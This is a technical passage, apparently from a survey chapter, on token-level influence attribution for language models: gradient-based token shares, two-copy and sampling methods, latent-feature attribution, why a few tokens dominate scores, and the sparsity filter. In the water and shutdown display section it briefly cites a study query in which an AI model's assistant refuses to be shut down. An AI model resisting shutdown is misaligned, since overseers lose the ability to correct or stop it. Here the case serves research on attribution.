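The first measure concerns the token as something to predict. Write $v = (G + \lambda I)^{-1} \nabla f(\theta)$ for the preconditioned query gradient, and multiply the loss on training token $d_t$ by $1 + \epsilon$. The influence score then changes at the rate

$$v^{\top} \nabla \log P(d_t \mid d_1, \dots, d_{t-1}),$$

which is the token's share in the split by loss term. The score depends linearly on the weight of each loss term, so reducing the weight from 1 to 0 lowers the score by exactly this amount. The share therefore answers a definite question: how much less would the document have influenced the completion if the model had still read this token, but training had never asked it to predict it?

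With a small step $\alpha$ along $v$, the two-pass calculation of these shares is

$$v^{\top} \nabla \log P(d_t \mid d_{<t}) \approx \frac{\log P_{\theta + \alpha v}(d_t \mid d_{<t}) - \log P_{\theta}(d_t \mid d_{<t})}{\alpha}.$$

Here $d_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before $d_t$. The step along $v$ makes the completion slightly more likely, and training tokens that also become more likely have positive shares. If $\alpha$ is 0.01 and the log-probability of "hydrogen" rises from −2.300 to −2.297, its share is 0.003/0.01 = 0.3.

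The step size $\alpha$ must be small enough that the log-probabilities change in proportion to it, but large enough that rounding doesn't hide the change. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, neighbouring values between 2 and 4 are about 0.016 apart, so the change of 0.003 in this example would disappear. Forward-mode automatic differentiation computes the same derivative without a finite step.

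### Input-token influence

The second measure concerns the token as context. Grosse and colleagues take the embedding of the token at position $s$, which is its first list of activations, multiply it by $1 + \epsilon_s$ and calculate how the document's influence score changes:

$$v^{\top} \nabla_\theta \frac{\partial \log P(d)}{\partial \epsilon_s} \approx \frac{1}{\alpha} \left( \frac{\partial \log P(d)}{\partial \epsilon_s}\bigg|_{\theta + \alpha v} - \frac{\partial \log P(d)}{\partial \epsilon_s}\bigg|_{\theta} \right).$$

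The derivative inside the brackets measures how much the document's total log-probability changes as that one embedding is scaled up. It equals the inner product of the embedding and its own gradient, and one backward pass supplies the gradients of all the embeddings. Two backward passes, one at each parameter setting, give the input-token influence of every token. If the derivative for "Water" is 1.500 at the original parameters and 1.504 after a step of 0.01, its input-token influence is 0.4. This means that scaling up the embedding of "Water" raises the document's log-probability more in the shifted model than in the original one.

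These values can rank the words in a document, but they cannot divide its influence score among them because they do not add up to that score. Their sum is the effect of strengthening all the embeddings together.

It is also much less clear what it means to erase an input. Grosse and colleagues write that they found no satisfying definition, and each of the obvious candidates has a drawback:

- Deleting the token moves every later token forward by one place and changes what the model has to predict next.
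- Replacing the token makes the result depend on the replacement. If "Ice" replaces "Water" in the example sentence, the sentence stays true and "hydrogen" is still a good prediction. If "Air" replaces it, the sentence becomes false.
- Setting the embedding to zero leaves a position that later tokens can still attend to, containing an input that the model never met in training.

Grosse and colleagues describe their method as setting the embedding to zero, but the formula measures only the effect of changing the embedding's size very slightly. The two agree only if the effect stays proportional to the change in size all the way down to zero, and in many transformers it probably doesn't. These models rescale the activations at each position to a standard size before each layer, which cancels part of the effect of a slightly smaller embedding but can't restore an embedding of zero. A word could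 therefore have almost no input-token influence by the formula even if removing it would have a large effect.

### The water and shutdown displays

Grosse and colleagues compare the position split with both measures on two training sequences, using their 52-billion-parameter model. The first query has the prompt "Water is composed of" and the completion "hydrogen and oxygen." The most influential training sequence for this query is a passage about hydrogen cars that contains the same sentence almost word for word. The position split gives a high share to "of", which looks irrelevant. Output-token influence is highest for "hydrogen" and input-token influence for "water".

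The three results are consistent. At "of", the model has to predict "hydrogen", and "water" makes this prediction possible. This is an easy case, though, because the document contains the query's sentence and a reader could have guessed the important words without calculation.

The shutdown query is harder. One of its influential sequences is a story about a man dying of thirst in a desert, facing a snake. The position split highlights words such as "he" and "well". Output-token influence highlights "monster", from the man's thought that a bite from this monster would be a quicker death than thirst. It also highlights "anything to drink", from a mention that he has nothing to drink.

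The one-token shift can't account for the difference, since the word before "monster" is "this". The sentence about the monster begins with "Well", so the update at that position may reflect losses from later in the sentence. Grosse and colleagues consider the output-token words more relevant to the query, and the words do concern survival, as does the assistant's refusal to be shut down. But they are judging which words look right in a single passage. A stronger test would train the model further on the passage, once without the losses on the highlighted tokens and once without the losses on the same number of randomly chosen tokens, and compare the effects on the assistant's reply. Grosse and colleagues report no quantitative test of either display.

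In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) ran such a test of a related method on a simpler kind of model. They trained BERT, an earlier language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Some reviews contain a rating such as 8/10, and the classifier relied on these numbers. Reversing the rating in 100 test reviews changed 34% of its predictions. For each test review, they took the most influential tenth of the training reviews and the least influential tenth. In each of these training reviews, they used the gradient of the influence score with respect to the input to find the token that the score was most sensitive to. A number from 1 to 10 was among the five most frequent of these tokens for 98% of the test reviews.

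The same method did much worse at revealing a second flaw, a model's reliance on words shared between two sentences. It detected this flaw 38% of the time, compared with 32% for influence scores that treated all tokens alike. The film-review result is encouraging for input gradients, but a classifier avoids the main difficulty, since its labels are separate from its text and no token is both an input and a target. Each list also pooled tokens from about 1,000 training reviews, so errors in any one review would matter far less than they would in a heatmap of a single document.

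## Token scores from updated and sampled models

The token shares described so far come from gradients at one setting of the parameters. A researcher can instead change the parameters and record how the log-probability of each training token changes. They could do this by training the model briefly on the generated text or by sampling many models close to the trained one.

### Training toward and away from the generated text

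Attribution is normally based on how training on a document would change the completion. In *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis*, Ko, Kang and colleagues (2024) instead considered how training on the query would change the model's loss on a training example. The two effects are equal for a very small change because the Hessian is symmetric, so swapping the two gradients leaves the influence formula unchanged.

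Ko and colleagues also compared the two effects by retraining image classifiers. The correlation was between 0.967 and 0.998 on three datasets for logistic regression, where retraining involves almost no randomness. It was above 0.85 for convolutional networks, with groups of training images instead of single images.

The reversal saves computation because only the single query needs gradients. The training examples, which may number in the millions, need only forward passes. On one vision model, computing gradients took up to 11 times as long as a forward pass.

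Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, applied this idea to open-ended text and to single tokens. They make two copies of the model and train each for ten steps, one toward the generated text and the other away from it. Up to a constant, each step is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta \pm \eta \, F^{-1} \nabla \log P(c \mid p),$$

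with a plus sign for the copy that moves toward the text. $F$ is a diagonal approximation to the Fisher information matrix. It holds one number per parameter, the average squared gradient of the training tokens' log-probabilities. Dividing by this number does the job of the inverse curvature, so a parameter moves less if the model's predictions on its training data depend on it strongly.

The scaling gives the same step as raising the text's log-probability with a penalty on parameter changes proportional to $\Delta\theta^{\top} F \Delta\theta$. Without the penalty, training on one short text could damage much of what the model had learned, and would also shift the log-probabilities of unrelated documents.

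Each training token then gets the score

$$\sigma(d_t) = \big| \log P_{\text{toward}}(d_t \mid d_{<t}) - \log P_{\text{away}}(d_t \mid d_{<t}) \big|.$$

If a token's log-probability is −1.10 in the first copy and −1.40 in the second, its score is 0.30. The document's score is the absolute difference between its average losses in the two copies.

For a very small update, this score approaches the size of output-token influence. Write $u = F^{-1} \nabla \log P(c \mid p)$ and take a single step of size $\eta$ in each direction. Then

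$$\log P_{\theta + \eta u}(d_t \mid d_{<t}) - \log P_{\theta - \eta u}(d_t \mid d_{<t}) \approx 2\eta \, u^{\top} \nabla \log P(d_t \mid d_{<t}).$$

Dividing by $2\eta$ gives output-token influence, with $F$ in place of $G + \lambda I$. Using two copies also makes the estimate more accurate. Suppose a token's log-probability changes by $0.3s + 2s^2$ when the parameters move a distance $s$ along $u$. A forward step of 0.1 raises it by 0.05, and a backward step of 0.1 lowers it by 0.01. The forward step alone gives a rate of 0.5, while half the difference between the two changes, divided by the step size, gives the correct rate of 0.3.

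Ten steps may take the model well outside this limit, and Berdoz and colleagues don't measure how far. The absolute value matters more to someone reading a heatmap, because a token that became less likely as the model trained toward the generated text gets the same colour as one that became more likely.

### How well the two-copy method works

Berdoz and colleagues trained two small models with the GPT-2 architecture, one on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia abstracts and the other on 2 million tokens of books from Project Gutenberg. To test a method, they trained the original model for one step on the training passages the method ranked highest, then measured how much the generated text's probability changed in either direction.

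On Wikipedia, the ten highest-ranked passages changed the probability by 77.7% on average, compared with 57.0% for ten passages chosen by BM25 and 8.8% for ten random passages. With one passage instead of ten, BM25's choice changed the probability more, by 159.1% compared with 133.8% for the highest-ranked passage. On the Gutenberg books, the top 20 passages changed the probability by 470.7%, compared with 258.5% for passages found by searching text embeddings and 42.8% for random passages.

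Training away from the text contributed more than training toward it. With the top three Wikipedia passages, the change was 83.4% using only the copy trained away from the text, 22.5% using only the copy trained toward it, and 101.2% using both.

In this test, a fall in probability counts as a success, and the test is itself a small update to the finished model, so it probably favours methods that work the same way. A retraining experiment gives better evidence, though it covers only four generated texts. Berdoz and colleagues removed the 20, 50 or 100 highest-ranked Gutenberg passages and trained the model again from scratch. The loss on the generated text rose more than when they removed passages chosen by other methods.

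All of these tests concern whole passages, and the only evidence for token scores is examples. In one example, the Wikipedia model responded to the prompt "Ancient Rome." by describing a civilization "centered on the city of Rome". The top-ranked training passage contains the same phrase, and the phrase's tokens have the highest scores. This example shows only that the method can find a shared phrase, though BM25's top-ranked passage doesn't contain it.

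The stylistic example is more informative. The prompt came from Edward P. Roe's novel *His Sombre Rivals*, and the model continued it as a confused first-person account of a battle. The top-ranked passage comes from the same novel, and its highest-scoring tokens include several uses of "I" and the words "flag", "fires" and "bullets". The three nouns don't appear in the printed part of the generated text. Berdoz and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown whether the highlighted tokens caused the output.

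### Sampling models near the trained one

The Bayesian influence function of Kreer and colleagues replaces the single trained model with a population of models whose parameters lie close to it. Suppose that the models in this population that are better at predicting "hydrogen" in a training document also tend to be better at predicting "oxygen" in the completion. The influence between the two tokens is then positive. Its value is a covariance across the population:

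$$B_{it} = \mathrm{Cov}_w\big(\log P_w(c_i), \; \log P_w(d_t)\big),$$

where $w$ stands for the parameters of a sampled model. Calculating this for every pair fills in the whole table of completion tokens and training tokens.

To see why a covariance measures influence, suppose each setting of the parameters appears in the population in proportion to

$$\exp\Big(-L(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2} \lVert w - \theta \rVert^2\Big),$$

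where $L$ is the total training loss, $\theta$ the trained parameters, and $\gamma$ a number that keeps the population close to them. Putting extra weight $\epsilon$ on the loss of training token $d_t$ multiplies this expression by $P_w(d_t)^{\epsilon}$, so models that predict the token well become more common. The population's average log-probability for $c_i$ then changes at a rate of exactly $B_{it}$. This argument needs no inverse Hessian and doesn't assume that training reached a minimum.

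If the population is roughly Gaussian and the log-probabilities change almost linearly across it, the covariance reduces to

$$\nabla \log P(c_i)^{\top} (H + \gamma I)^{-1} \, \nabla \log P(d_t).$$

This is a cell in the loss-term table, with $\gamma$ as the damping. Where the log-probabilities are nonlinear, the covariance also includes effects that the gradients don't capture.

Kreer and colleagues sample the models with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. Starting from the trained parameters, the procedure repeatedly takes a gradient step on a small batch of training text, pulls the parameters back toward their starting point, and adds random noise to keep them moving around the trained model. At each draw, they run the current model on all the documents and queries and record the loss on every token. They then compute the covariances from these losses.

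For their main examples, Kreer and colleagues made five runs of 1,000 draws each on Pythia-2.8B, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters. The strongest correlations were between translations, alternative spellings and words with related meanings. "She" correlated with the French "elle", "3" with "three", and "objectives" with "goals" and "motives". Most of these pairs have little spelling in common, so similar spelling can't explain their correlations. But Kreer and colleagues selected these examples and don't report how often such pairs have the strongest correlations.

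These examples also cover a different part of the network from earlier token displays. Kreer and colleagues let only the attention weights vary, whereas Grosse and colleagues held attention fixed and used the multilayer perceptron layers. This choice may partly explain why their displays differ.

Results for whole documents are weaker. Kreer and colleagues scored 400 training sequences for their influence on an AI assistant's answer about its objectives. On Pythia-2.8B, neither their method nor EK-FAC gave high ranks to sequences with an obvious connection to the answer.

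Kreer and colleagues also fine-tuned a 14-million-parameter Pythia model on 100 random halves of a set of Wikipedia texts and checked how well each method predicted the resulting losses. The average correlation was 0.22 for EK-FAC, 0.20 for gradient dot products and 0.11 for sampling, even with the best settings from a wide search. Sampling matched EK-FAC on an image classifier, so they attribute its lower correlation here to the difficulty of sampling language models well. The token correlations come from the same kind of sampler, and nobody has checked them by retraining.

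### The same tokens at different points in training

Researchers can also compute the covariance at earlier checkpoints, since it doesn't require a finished model. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) tracked token influence through the training of a 14-million-parameter Pythia model. They sorted tokens by their role in the text into classes such as opening delimiters, closing delimiters and parts of words. They then averaged the correlations between tokens for each pair of classes, leaving out pairs of identical tokens.

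Very early in training, learning to predict opening delimiters helps the model predict closing ones, and vice versa. On average, the effect soon reverses as the model learns to tell them apart. But when Lee and colleagues looked at each type of bracket separately, they found that a mutual benefit developed as training went on for curly, square and angle brackets, though not for parentheses.

Retraining shows that such reversals can be real. Lee and colleagues trained a small linear network to list the features of eight living things. The example of a dog helped the network learn about sparrows while it was learning to separate animals from plants. Later, when the network was learning to separate mammals from birds, the same example worsened its predictions about sparrows. Retraining the network without the dog example gave a similar pattern.

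Influence can also rise and then fall. If "Harry Potter" appears in a text and "Harry" comes up again later, the model can predict "Potter" by copying the earlier pattern. Lee and colleagues call the repeated token an induction token. In the Pythia model, influence between induction tokens began to grow after about 128 training steps, kept growing for about 30,000 steps, and then declined.

To test whether the timing mattered, Lee and colleagues trained a 3-million-parameter model several times from the same starting point. In each run, they quadrupled the loss on induction tokens during a different 500-step window. In the windows starting at steps 4,000 and 5,000, when influence between these tokens was rising quickly, the extra weight made the copying mechanism develop sooner. In much earlier windows, it delayed the mechanism or prevented it from forming properly. This experiment directly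 tests token weights, but for a whole class of tokens rather than the particular tokens highlighted in a heatmap.

A heatmap from the final checkpoint can give a low score to a token even if the model learned something important from it much earlier in training. TracIn includes earlier checkpoints, but Lee and colleagues point out that positive and negative effects from different stages of training can cancel out in its total score.

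### Correlated tokens and latent features

In *Correcting Influence*, Yu, Ghosal and Gan argue that the loss-term split itself assumes the tokens in a training example are independent, although words in a text are strongly related. A token's score would then mix its own effect with those of the tokens around it, making the score unreliable.

The split does not require the tokens to be independent, because their conditional log-probabilities add up exactly to the log-probability of the full text, however strongly the tokens depend on one another. That dependence does matter if a reader takes a token's share to be the effect of one word in isolation from its context.

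Yu, Ghosal and Gan propose dividing the score among features inside the network instead. They insert a sparse autoencoder at a middle layer, a small network that rewrites the activations at each position as a list of features, most of them zero. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable concept. The parameters above this layer supply the gradients for the influence score. Write $I(r)$ for the document's score as a function of its feature values $r$. The contribution of feature $j$ at position $s$ is

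$$A_{s,j} = r_{s,j} \, \frac{\partial I}{\partial r_{s,j}}.$$

*Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (Yao, Yu et al., 2026) applies this formula to models that process images as well as text, adding up contributions over the tokens of a phrase or the patches of an image region.

Summing the contributions of all features at one position gives the rate at which the score changes when those features are all scaled up by the same factor. Input-token influence makes the same calculation for a token's embedding. The feature method therefore measures a position's role as context, while the loss-term split measures a token's role as a prediction target. The feature method doesn't isolate single words, because by the middle layers attention has already mixed earlier text into each position.

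Yu, Ghosal and Gan report that 83.5% of feature pairs were nearly uncorrelated in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 2.0% of pairs before the autoencoder and 64.9% for the text embeddings. These figures show that the features are less entangled, but they don't measure dependence between tokens at different positions, which was the objection.

Their main test removes features while the model answers multiple-choice questions. Removing the 50 features with the most influence at layer 10 changed 64.6% of the Llama model's answers, and removing 100 changed 96.4%. Removing features chosen by influence had a larger effect than removing features chosen by activity or frequency. Yao and colleagues found the same with a Gemma model that answers questions about images. Removing the top 256 features by influence changed 38.3% of its predictions, compared with 8.3% for the top 256 by activity.

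These results show that the method finds features the model uses, but not that the highlighted training tokens taught the model to use them. Testing that would require changing the training data, which Yu, Ghosal and Gan leave to future work. They also don't compare their method with standard attribution methods. Inserting the autoencoder changes the model being explained, lowering the Llama model's accuracy from 72.8% to 70.4%.

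The heatmaps suggest that features can connect texts that describe a problem differently. For a medical question about low urine output after surgery, the most influential training example involved a patient with heart trouble. In both texts, the same features were active on words about urine output, low blood pressure and kidney measurements.

### What each method holds fixed and what it costs

| Method | Held fixed | Main computation | Do token scores add up to the document's score? |
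|---|---|---|---|
| Two updated copies (Berdoz and colleagues) | The training documents, while the parameters move | 20 gradient steps per query, then two forward passes over every document | Only if the signs are kept |
| Sampled models (Kreer and colleagues) | The training documents, while the parameters vary at random | Thousands of draws, each with a forward pass over every document and query | Yes for covariances, no for correlations |
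| Latent features (Yu, Ghosal and Gan) | The parameters and the query, while the document's features vary | One inverse-curvature calculation per query, then two backward passes per document | No |

With two updated copies, the tokens' signed changes in log-probability add up exactly to the document's change, however large the update is, because a document's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Dividing by the number of tokens gives the change in average loss. The absolute values of the changes generally don't add up to the document's change. For example, changes of 0.30, −0.12 and 0.02 add up to 0.20, but their absolute values add up to 0.44.

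The feature contributions don't add up to the document's score for a different reason. Suppose the score is the product of two features with values 2 and 3, which is 6. Each feature's contribution is its value times the derivative of the score with respect to it. That is also 6, so the contributions total 12. Yu, Ghosal and Gan derive an exact version that averages the derivative as all the features grow from zero to their actual values, which would give each feature 3 here. They use the derivative at the final values instead because it takes much less computation.

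For 400 documents and one query, the two-copy method needs 800 forward passes over documents. Sampling with 2,000 draws needs 800,000, but the same draws can be used for many queries and give scores for every pair of tokens. In a test with 400 sequences and 18 queries, Kreer and colleagues found that sampling was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC on the largest models. Much of EK-FAC's time went into estimating the curvature. A researcher can reuse that estimate for later queries, so EK-FAC's disadvantage would shrink with more queries.

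The feature method takes about two seconds per pair of training example and query on the Llama model. Most of that time goes to the inverse-curvature calculation, which can be done once per query and reused for all its training examples. Yu, Ghosal and Gan still apply the method only to the 1% to 10% of training examples whose gradients are most similar to the query's.

For a corpus of 10 million sequences, the two-copy method would need 20 million forward passes per query, and sampling with 2,000 draws would need 20 billion. Sampling is therefore practical only for a short list of documents that another method has already found.

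## Why a few tokens often supply most of a score

Token scores are often very uneven, whatever the method. In a 512-token document, one or two tokens can supply most of the influence. Much of this unevenness comes from cross-entropy, the loss that language models train on, which is the negative log-probability of the next token. The gradient of this loss is close to zero for any token that the model already predicts well.

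### The factor 1 − p

Before it computes probabilities, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score called a logit. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, its probability is $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. When the token that actually comes next is $y$, the loss is

$$-\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

The derivative of the second term with respect to $z_i$ is $p_i$. The gradient of the loss therefore has the entry $p_y - 1$ for the actual token and $p_i$ for each of the others. The entries for the other tokens add up to $1 - p_y$, so the whole gradient shrinks roughly in proportion to $1 - p_y$ as $p_y$ rises. Yu and colleagues show that its length lies between $1 - p_y$ and $\sqrt{2}\,(1 - p_y)$.

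If a model with a three-token vocabulary gives the actual token a probability of 0.10 and the others 0.60 and 0.30, the gradient is (−0.90, 0.60, 0.30), with length 1.12. If the probabilities are instead 0.99, 0.006 and 0.004, the gradient is (−0.01, 0.006, 0.004), with length 0.012. The factor $1 - p$ is 0.90 in the first case and 0.01 in the second, and the first gradient is about 90 times longer.

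An influence score includes a factor of one minus the token's probability twice, once for the completion token and once for the training token. If both tokens have a probability of 0.10, the two factors multiply to 0.81. If both have a probability of 0.99, the product is 0.0001, which is 8,100 times smaller. In the completion "George Washington", suppose "George" has a probability of 0.5 and therefore a factor of 0.5, while "Washington" has a probability of 0.9 and a factor of 0.1. A document's score for this completion will probably depend mostly on how the document affects "George".

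The factor $1 - p$ controls the gradient at the logits, but influence scores use parameter gradients, which backpropagation computes by multiplying the logit gradient by a matrix that differs from token to token. Yu and colleagues point out that this gives an upper limit on the parameter gradient that is proportional to $1 - p$, but no lower limit without a further assumption. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the amount by which each layer stretches a gradient lies between two fixed values, and derives limits in both directions at every layer. These limits can be very far apart because the amounts multiply across layers. If each layer could halve or double a gradient, the upper limit after ten layers would be about a million times the lower one. In theory, then, less probable tokens tend to have larger parameter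 gradients, but a particular token with probability 0.10 can still have a smaller one than a token with probability 0.99.

### Why unlikely draws must have large gradients

When a model samples a completion from its own probabilities, the average gradient of each token's log-probability is exactly zero. Averaging over the tokens it might draw gives

$$\sum_y p_y \nabla \log p_y = \sum_y \nabla p_y = \nabla \sum_y p_y = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

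The first step uses $\nabla \log p_y = \nabla p_y / p_y$, and the last holds because the probabilities always add up to 1.

Suppose only two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to the first token's logit is 0.01 if the model draws the first token and −0.99 if it draws the second. The gradients cancel on average, since 0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0. But the unlikely token accounts for 99% of the gradient's expected squared length, even though the model draws it once in a hundred times.

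Before a completion token is drawn, its expected contribution to any document's score is zero, because a document that makes the likely token more probable must make the alternatives less probable. In a long sampled completion, most tokens will therefore contribute little, and the few surprising ones can make large contributions of either sign.

The result is exact only if the model studied also generated the completion, sampling from its unadjusted probabilities. Always picking the most probable token violates this condition, as does using a completion from another model. Grosse and colleagues took many of their completions from a fine-tuned assistant larger than the pretrained models they analysed. Those models may have assigned quite low probability to some of the assistant's wording, which would give more tokens a large factor.

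People wrote most training text, so the average gradient on it need not be zero either. *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training* (2026) splits the output-layer gradient into two parts. One comes from the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the true frequencies of the next word, and the other from the randomness of which word appeared. When a model fits its data well, the mismatch is small, so the same pattern of many small gradients and a few large ones should hold approximately.

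### Measured gradient sizes

Nobody seems to have published measurements of how influence scores are typically distributed over the tokens of a completion. The closest evidence comes from reinforcement learning, where researchers have compared the gradients of likely and unlikely tokens in model-generated text.

Yang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on logic puzzles with GRPO and sorted the tokens into four groups by probability. Across ten batches, the gradient norm over all the model's parameters was roughly proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. When they updated the model using only tokens with a probability below 0.25, the resulting changes in probability closely resembled those from an update using all the tokens. This update changed the probabilities of tokens above 0.75 more than an update using only those tokens did.

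*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) measured a quantity closer to a token score, the ratio of a token's probability after an update to its probability before. For small changes, this ratio gives the change in log-probability, which the two-pass calculation of output-token influence measures. The theory predicts that the variance of the ratio grows as $(1 - p)^2$, where $p$ is the token's probability, and the fitted exponent was 1.90 ± 0.14. The probabilities of likely tokens therefore barely change when the parameters change, whatever caused the change.

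In some data, most tokens have a small factor. *SoFT* (2026), which adjusts the training targets for fine-tuning, reports that in one source of tool-use data the model already gave 87.0% of tokens a probability above 0.9, which means a factor below 0.1. If the probabilities of those tokens averaged 0.99 and those of the remaining 13% averaged 0.5, that 13% would supply about 88% of the total. Records of tool use are probably more predictable than ordinary prose, so the 87.0% figure is likely near the high end.

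The unlikely tokens are often words that set the direction of an argument rather than state a fact. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) looked at the 10% of tokens with the highest loss in long reasoning texts used for fine-tuning. Typical examples were "Perhaps", "probably" and "Another" in texts written by DeepSeek-R1, and "Thus", "indeed" and "yields" in texts by gpt-oss-120b. Several other words would often have fitted just as well in their place. A document could get a high score mainly for making one of these tokens more likely.

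### Small gradients and well-learned text

The same factor can make whole documents look uninfluential. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, describe a "low-loss penalty": training examples that the model predicts confidently have small gradients, so they consistently look uninfluential. Hammoudeh and Lowd accept that gradient size does affect training, but argue that existing estimators often give it too much weight.

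The penalty on a single token is largest when the model has learned that token best. Suppose a document taught the model that water contains hydrogen, and training raised the probability of "hydrogen" in that document from 0.01 to 0.99. The token's factor was 0.99 when the model had the most to learn from it, but is 0.01 at the final parameters. Yu and colleagues remove this factor by replacing the cross-entropy loss with one based on log-odds.

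A small gradient also doesn't mean a token can be left out of training. When Yang and colleagues excluded the high-probability tokens from their updates, the model did significantly worse on the puzzles. Each of these tokens has little effect alone, but there are many of them.

### What multiplies the differences

The factor $1 - p$ explains why most tokens contribute little, but it can't explain why one token would supply 90% of a score, because it never exceeds 1. For a misprint with a probability of one in a million, the factor is only 11% larger than for a word with a probability of 0.10. If a document has 50 tokens at 0.10, this factor alone would give each of them about 2% of the total.

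Explaining more extreme cases requires other multipliers. The formula for a pair of positions multiplies two similarities, and both depend on the vectors' sizes as well as their directions. If a token is three times stronger than another in each of four factors that are multiplied together, it contributes 81 times as much.

Activation size is one such multiplier. At the output layer, the gradient is the prediction error multiplied by the final activations, so for the same error, doubling the activations doubles the gradient. Many transformers rescale activations before each attention or perceptron layer, which removes most differences in size there. But a perceptron layer contains at least two weight matrices, and the inputs to the last one are not rescaled.

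Some of these activations are extremely large. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, rounded only the inputs of that last matrix to 8-bit numbers, using one fixed scale for all tokens. This did almost as much damage as rounding the inputs of nearly every layer, which reduced a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy at finding facts in long texts to almost zero. A fixed scale does this much harm when a few values are so large that all the others round to nearly the same number.

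The curvature correction is another multiplier. It divides by the curvature plus a damping term, which gives more weight to directions that are rare in the training data. Grosse and colleagues set the damping to a tenth of each layer's average curvature. A direction with no measured curvature then gets 11 times the weight of an average direction, and about 1,000 times the weight of one whose curvature is 100 times the average. A token whose gradient lies in a rare direction can therefore supply a large share of the score if the query's gradient also has a component in that direction. Yu and colleagues used a damping of $10^{-12}$ for EK-FAC, which probably left this extra weight almost unlimited.

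The correction also reduces the weight of common gradient components. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* tunes its version to reduce about 1,000 of 65,000 components, including those that represent the template shared by all the questions in a task. Otherwise, the template's tokens could dominate the scores of every document with a similar format.

Repetition can concentrate influence on one word even if no single occurrence stands out. Suppose 100 different tokens each contribute 0.01 with a random sign. Their total will typically have a magnitude of about 0.10, because most of the contributions cancel. Ten occurrences of one word that each contribute +0.01 reach the same total. Repetition can also weaken this effect, because a model that can copy from earlier text predicts later occurrences more confidently, which lowers their $1 - p$ factors.

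### The first token in a sequence

The first token often has unusually large activations and gradients, whatever word it is. *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (2025) found tokens with exceptionally large activations in every series of language models it examined, including Llama, Phi and Qwen, and the first token was the clearest case. Within one model, all these activations point in nearly the same direction.

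Large activations at the first positions of sequences could make unrelated texts appear similar. When these activations enter a layer without rescaling, the first positions of any two sequences have a large activation product. This should affect plain gradient dot products more than K-FAC or EK-FAC. The activations share a direction that appears in every training sequence, so curvature along it is high and the K-FAC and EK-FAC corrections give it little weight.

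Chen and colleagues compared the size of the gradient at the first token with the average over the next 31, measured at the input to the attention layers. They did this in two models they trained and four public models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The median ratio was typically between 10 and 100. The ratio for a single document may well be lower, because they averaged gradients over a whole batch before measuring their size, which cancels inconsistent gradients at ordinary positions.

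A few tokens often supply most of a score because many attention heads place much of their weight on the first token, a pattern called an attention sink. In the backward pass, every later prediction sends gradient back to the first position in proportion to that weight. If 500 later tokens each give the first token 0.4 of their attention and send back similar gradients, it receives 200 times the gradient of one token. When Chen and colleagues weakened the gradients along this path in a 300-million-parameter model, the ratio fell from about 40 to 5.6.

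The first token's amplified gradient affects a split by position but hardly affects a split by loss term, which assigns that gradient to the later tokens whose losses cause it. The effect also depends on which layers the score includes. Chen and colleagues found that the perceptron layers amplified the first token's gradient much less than the attention layers did, and Grosse and colleagues used only the perceptron layers. A display of scores by position that included the attention layers could strongly colour the first word of a sequence, whatever that word was.

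### The sparsity ratio

Grosse and colleagues measure concentration with a single number. If $a_t$ is the contribution of training token $t$, the sparsity ratio is

$$\rho = \frac{\lVert a \rVert_2}{\lVert a \rVert_1} = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_t a_t^2}}{\sum_t |a_t|}.$$

Squaring gives more weight to large contributions, so the ratio rises as fewer tokens supply most of the total. For example, the absolute values of the contributions 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02 add up to 1, and their squares add up to 0.8138. The ratio is the square root of 0.8138 divided by 1, or about 0.90.

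If $k$ tokens contribute equally and the rest contribute nothing, the ratio is $1/\sqrt{k}$, which is 1 for one token, 0.71 for two and 0.58 for three. The lowest possible ratio for a 512-token sequence is 0.04, when all the tokens contribute equally. Grosse and colleagues set a threshold of 2/3, which falls between the values for two and three equal tokens.

The threshold also limits how small the largest share can be. If $s_t$ is a token's share of the total absolute contribution, the squared ratio is $\sum_t s_t^2$. This sum can't be larger than the largest share, because the shares add up to 1. A document above the threshold must therefore have at least one token with more than 4/9, or about 44%, of the total. Any document in which one token has more than two-thirds of the total exceeds the threshold.

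The ratio doesn't depend on the contributions' signs or overall size. A document with contributions of 0.50 and −0.40 has a score of only 0.10, but its ratio is 0.71. Normalising scores by gradient size, as Sindlinger and colleagues and *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* do, doesn't change the ratio, because it divides all of a document's contributions by the same number.

### Are the sparse documents spurious?

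Grosse and colleagues marked documents above the threshold as spurious because these documents often looked irrelevant to the query. Unless they say otherwise, their examples are the most influential sequences below the threshold. They did not determine whether the extreme concentration came from an error in the calculation or from real influence.

Estimation error is a plausible cause. The curvature correction divides by estimated values, and the estimate may be much too low for a direction that seldom appears in the sample. A token with a gradient in that direction would then receive a large contribution by accident. This would fit the fact that many documents whose scores come from a few tokens look irrelevant, since the error doesn't depend on the document's meaning.

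But the filter would also remove some documents that deserve a high score. For example, a long passage about cars might mention once that water is composed of hydrogen and oxygen. If, by loss term, "hydrogen" contributes 0.30 and 100 other tokens contribute 0.001 each, the ratio is 0.75, and the filter rejects the passage because its evidence is concentrated in one token. If the passage repeated the fact twice more, with another 0.30 each time, the ratio would fall to 0.52 and the filter would keep the passage. The filter therefore favours documents that repeat a fact over documents that state it once.

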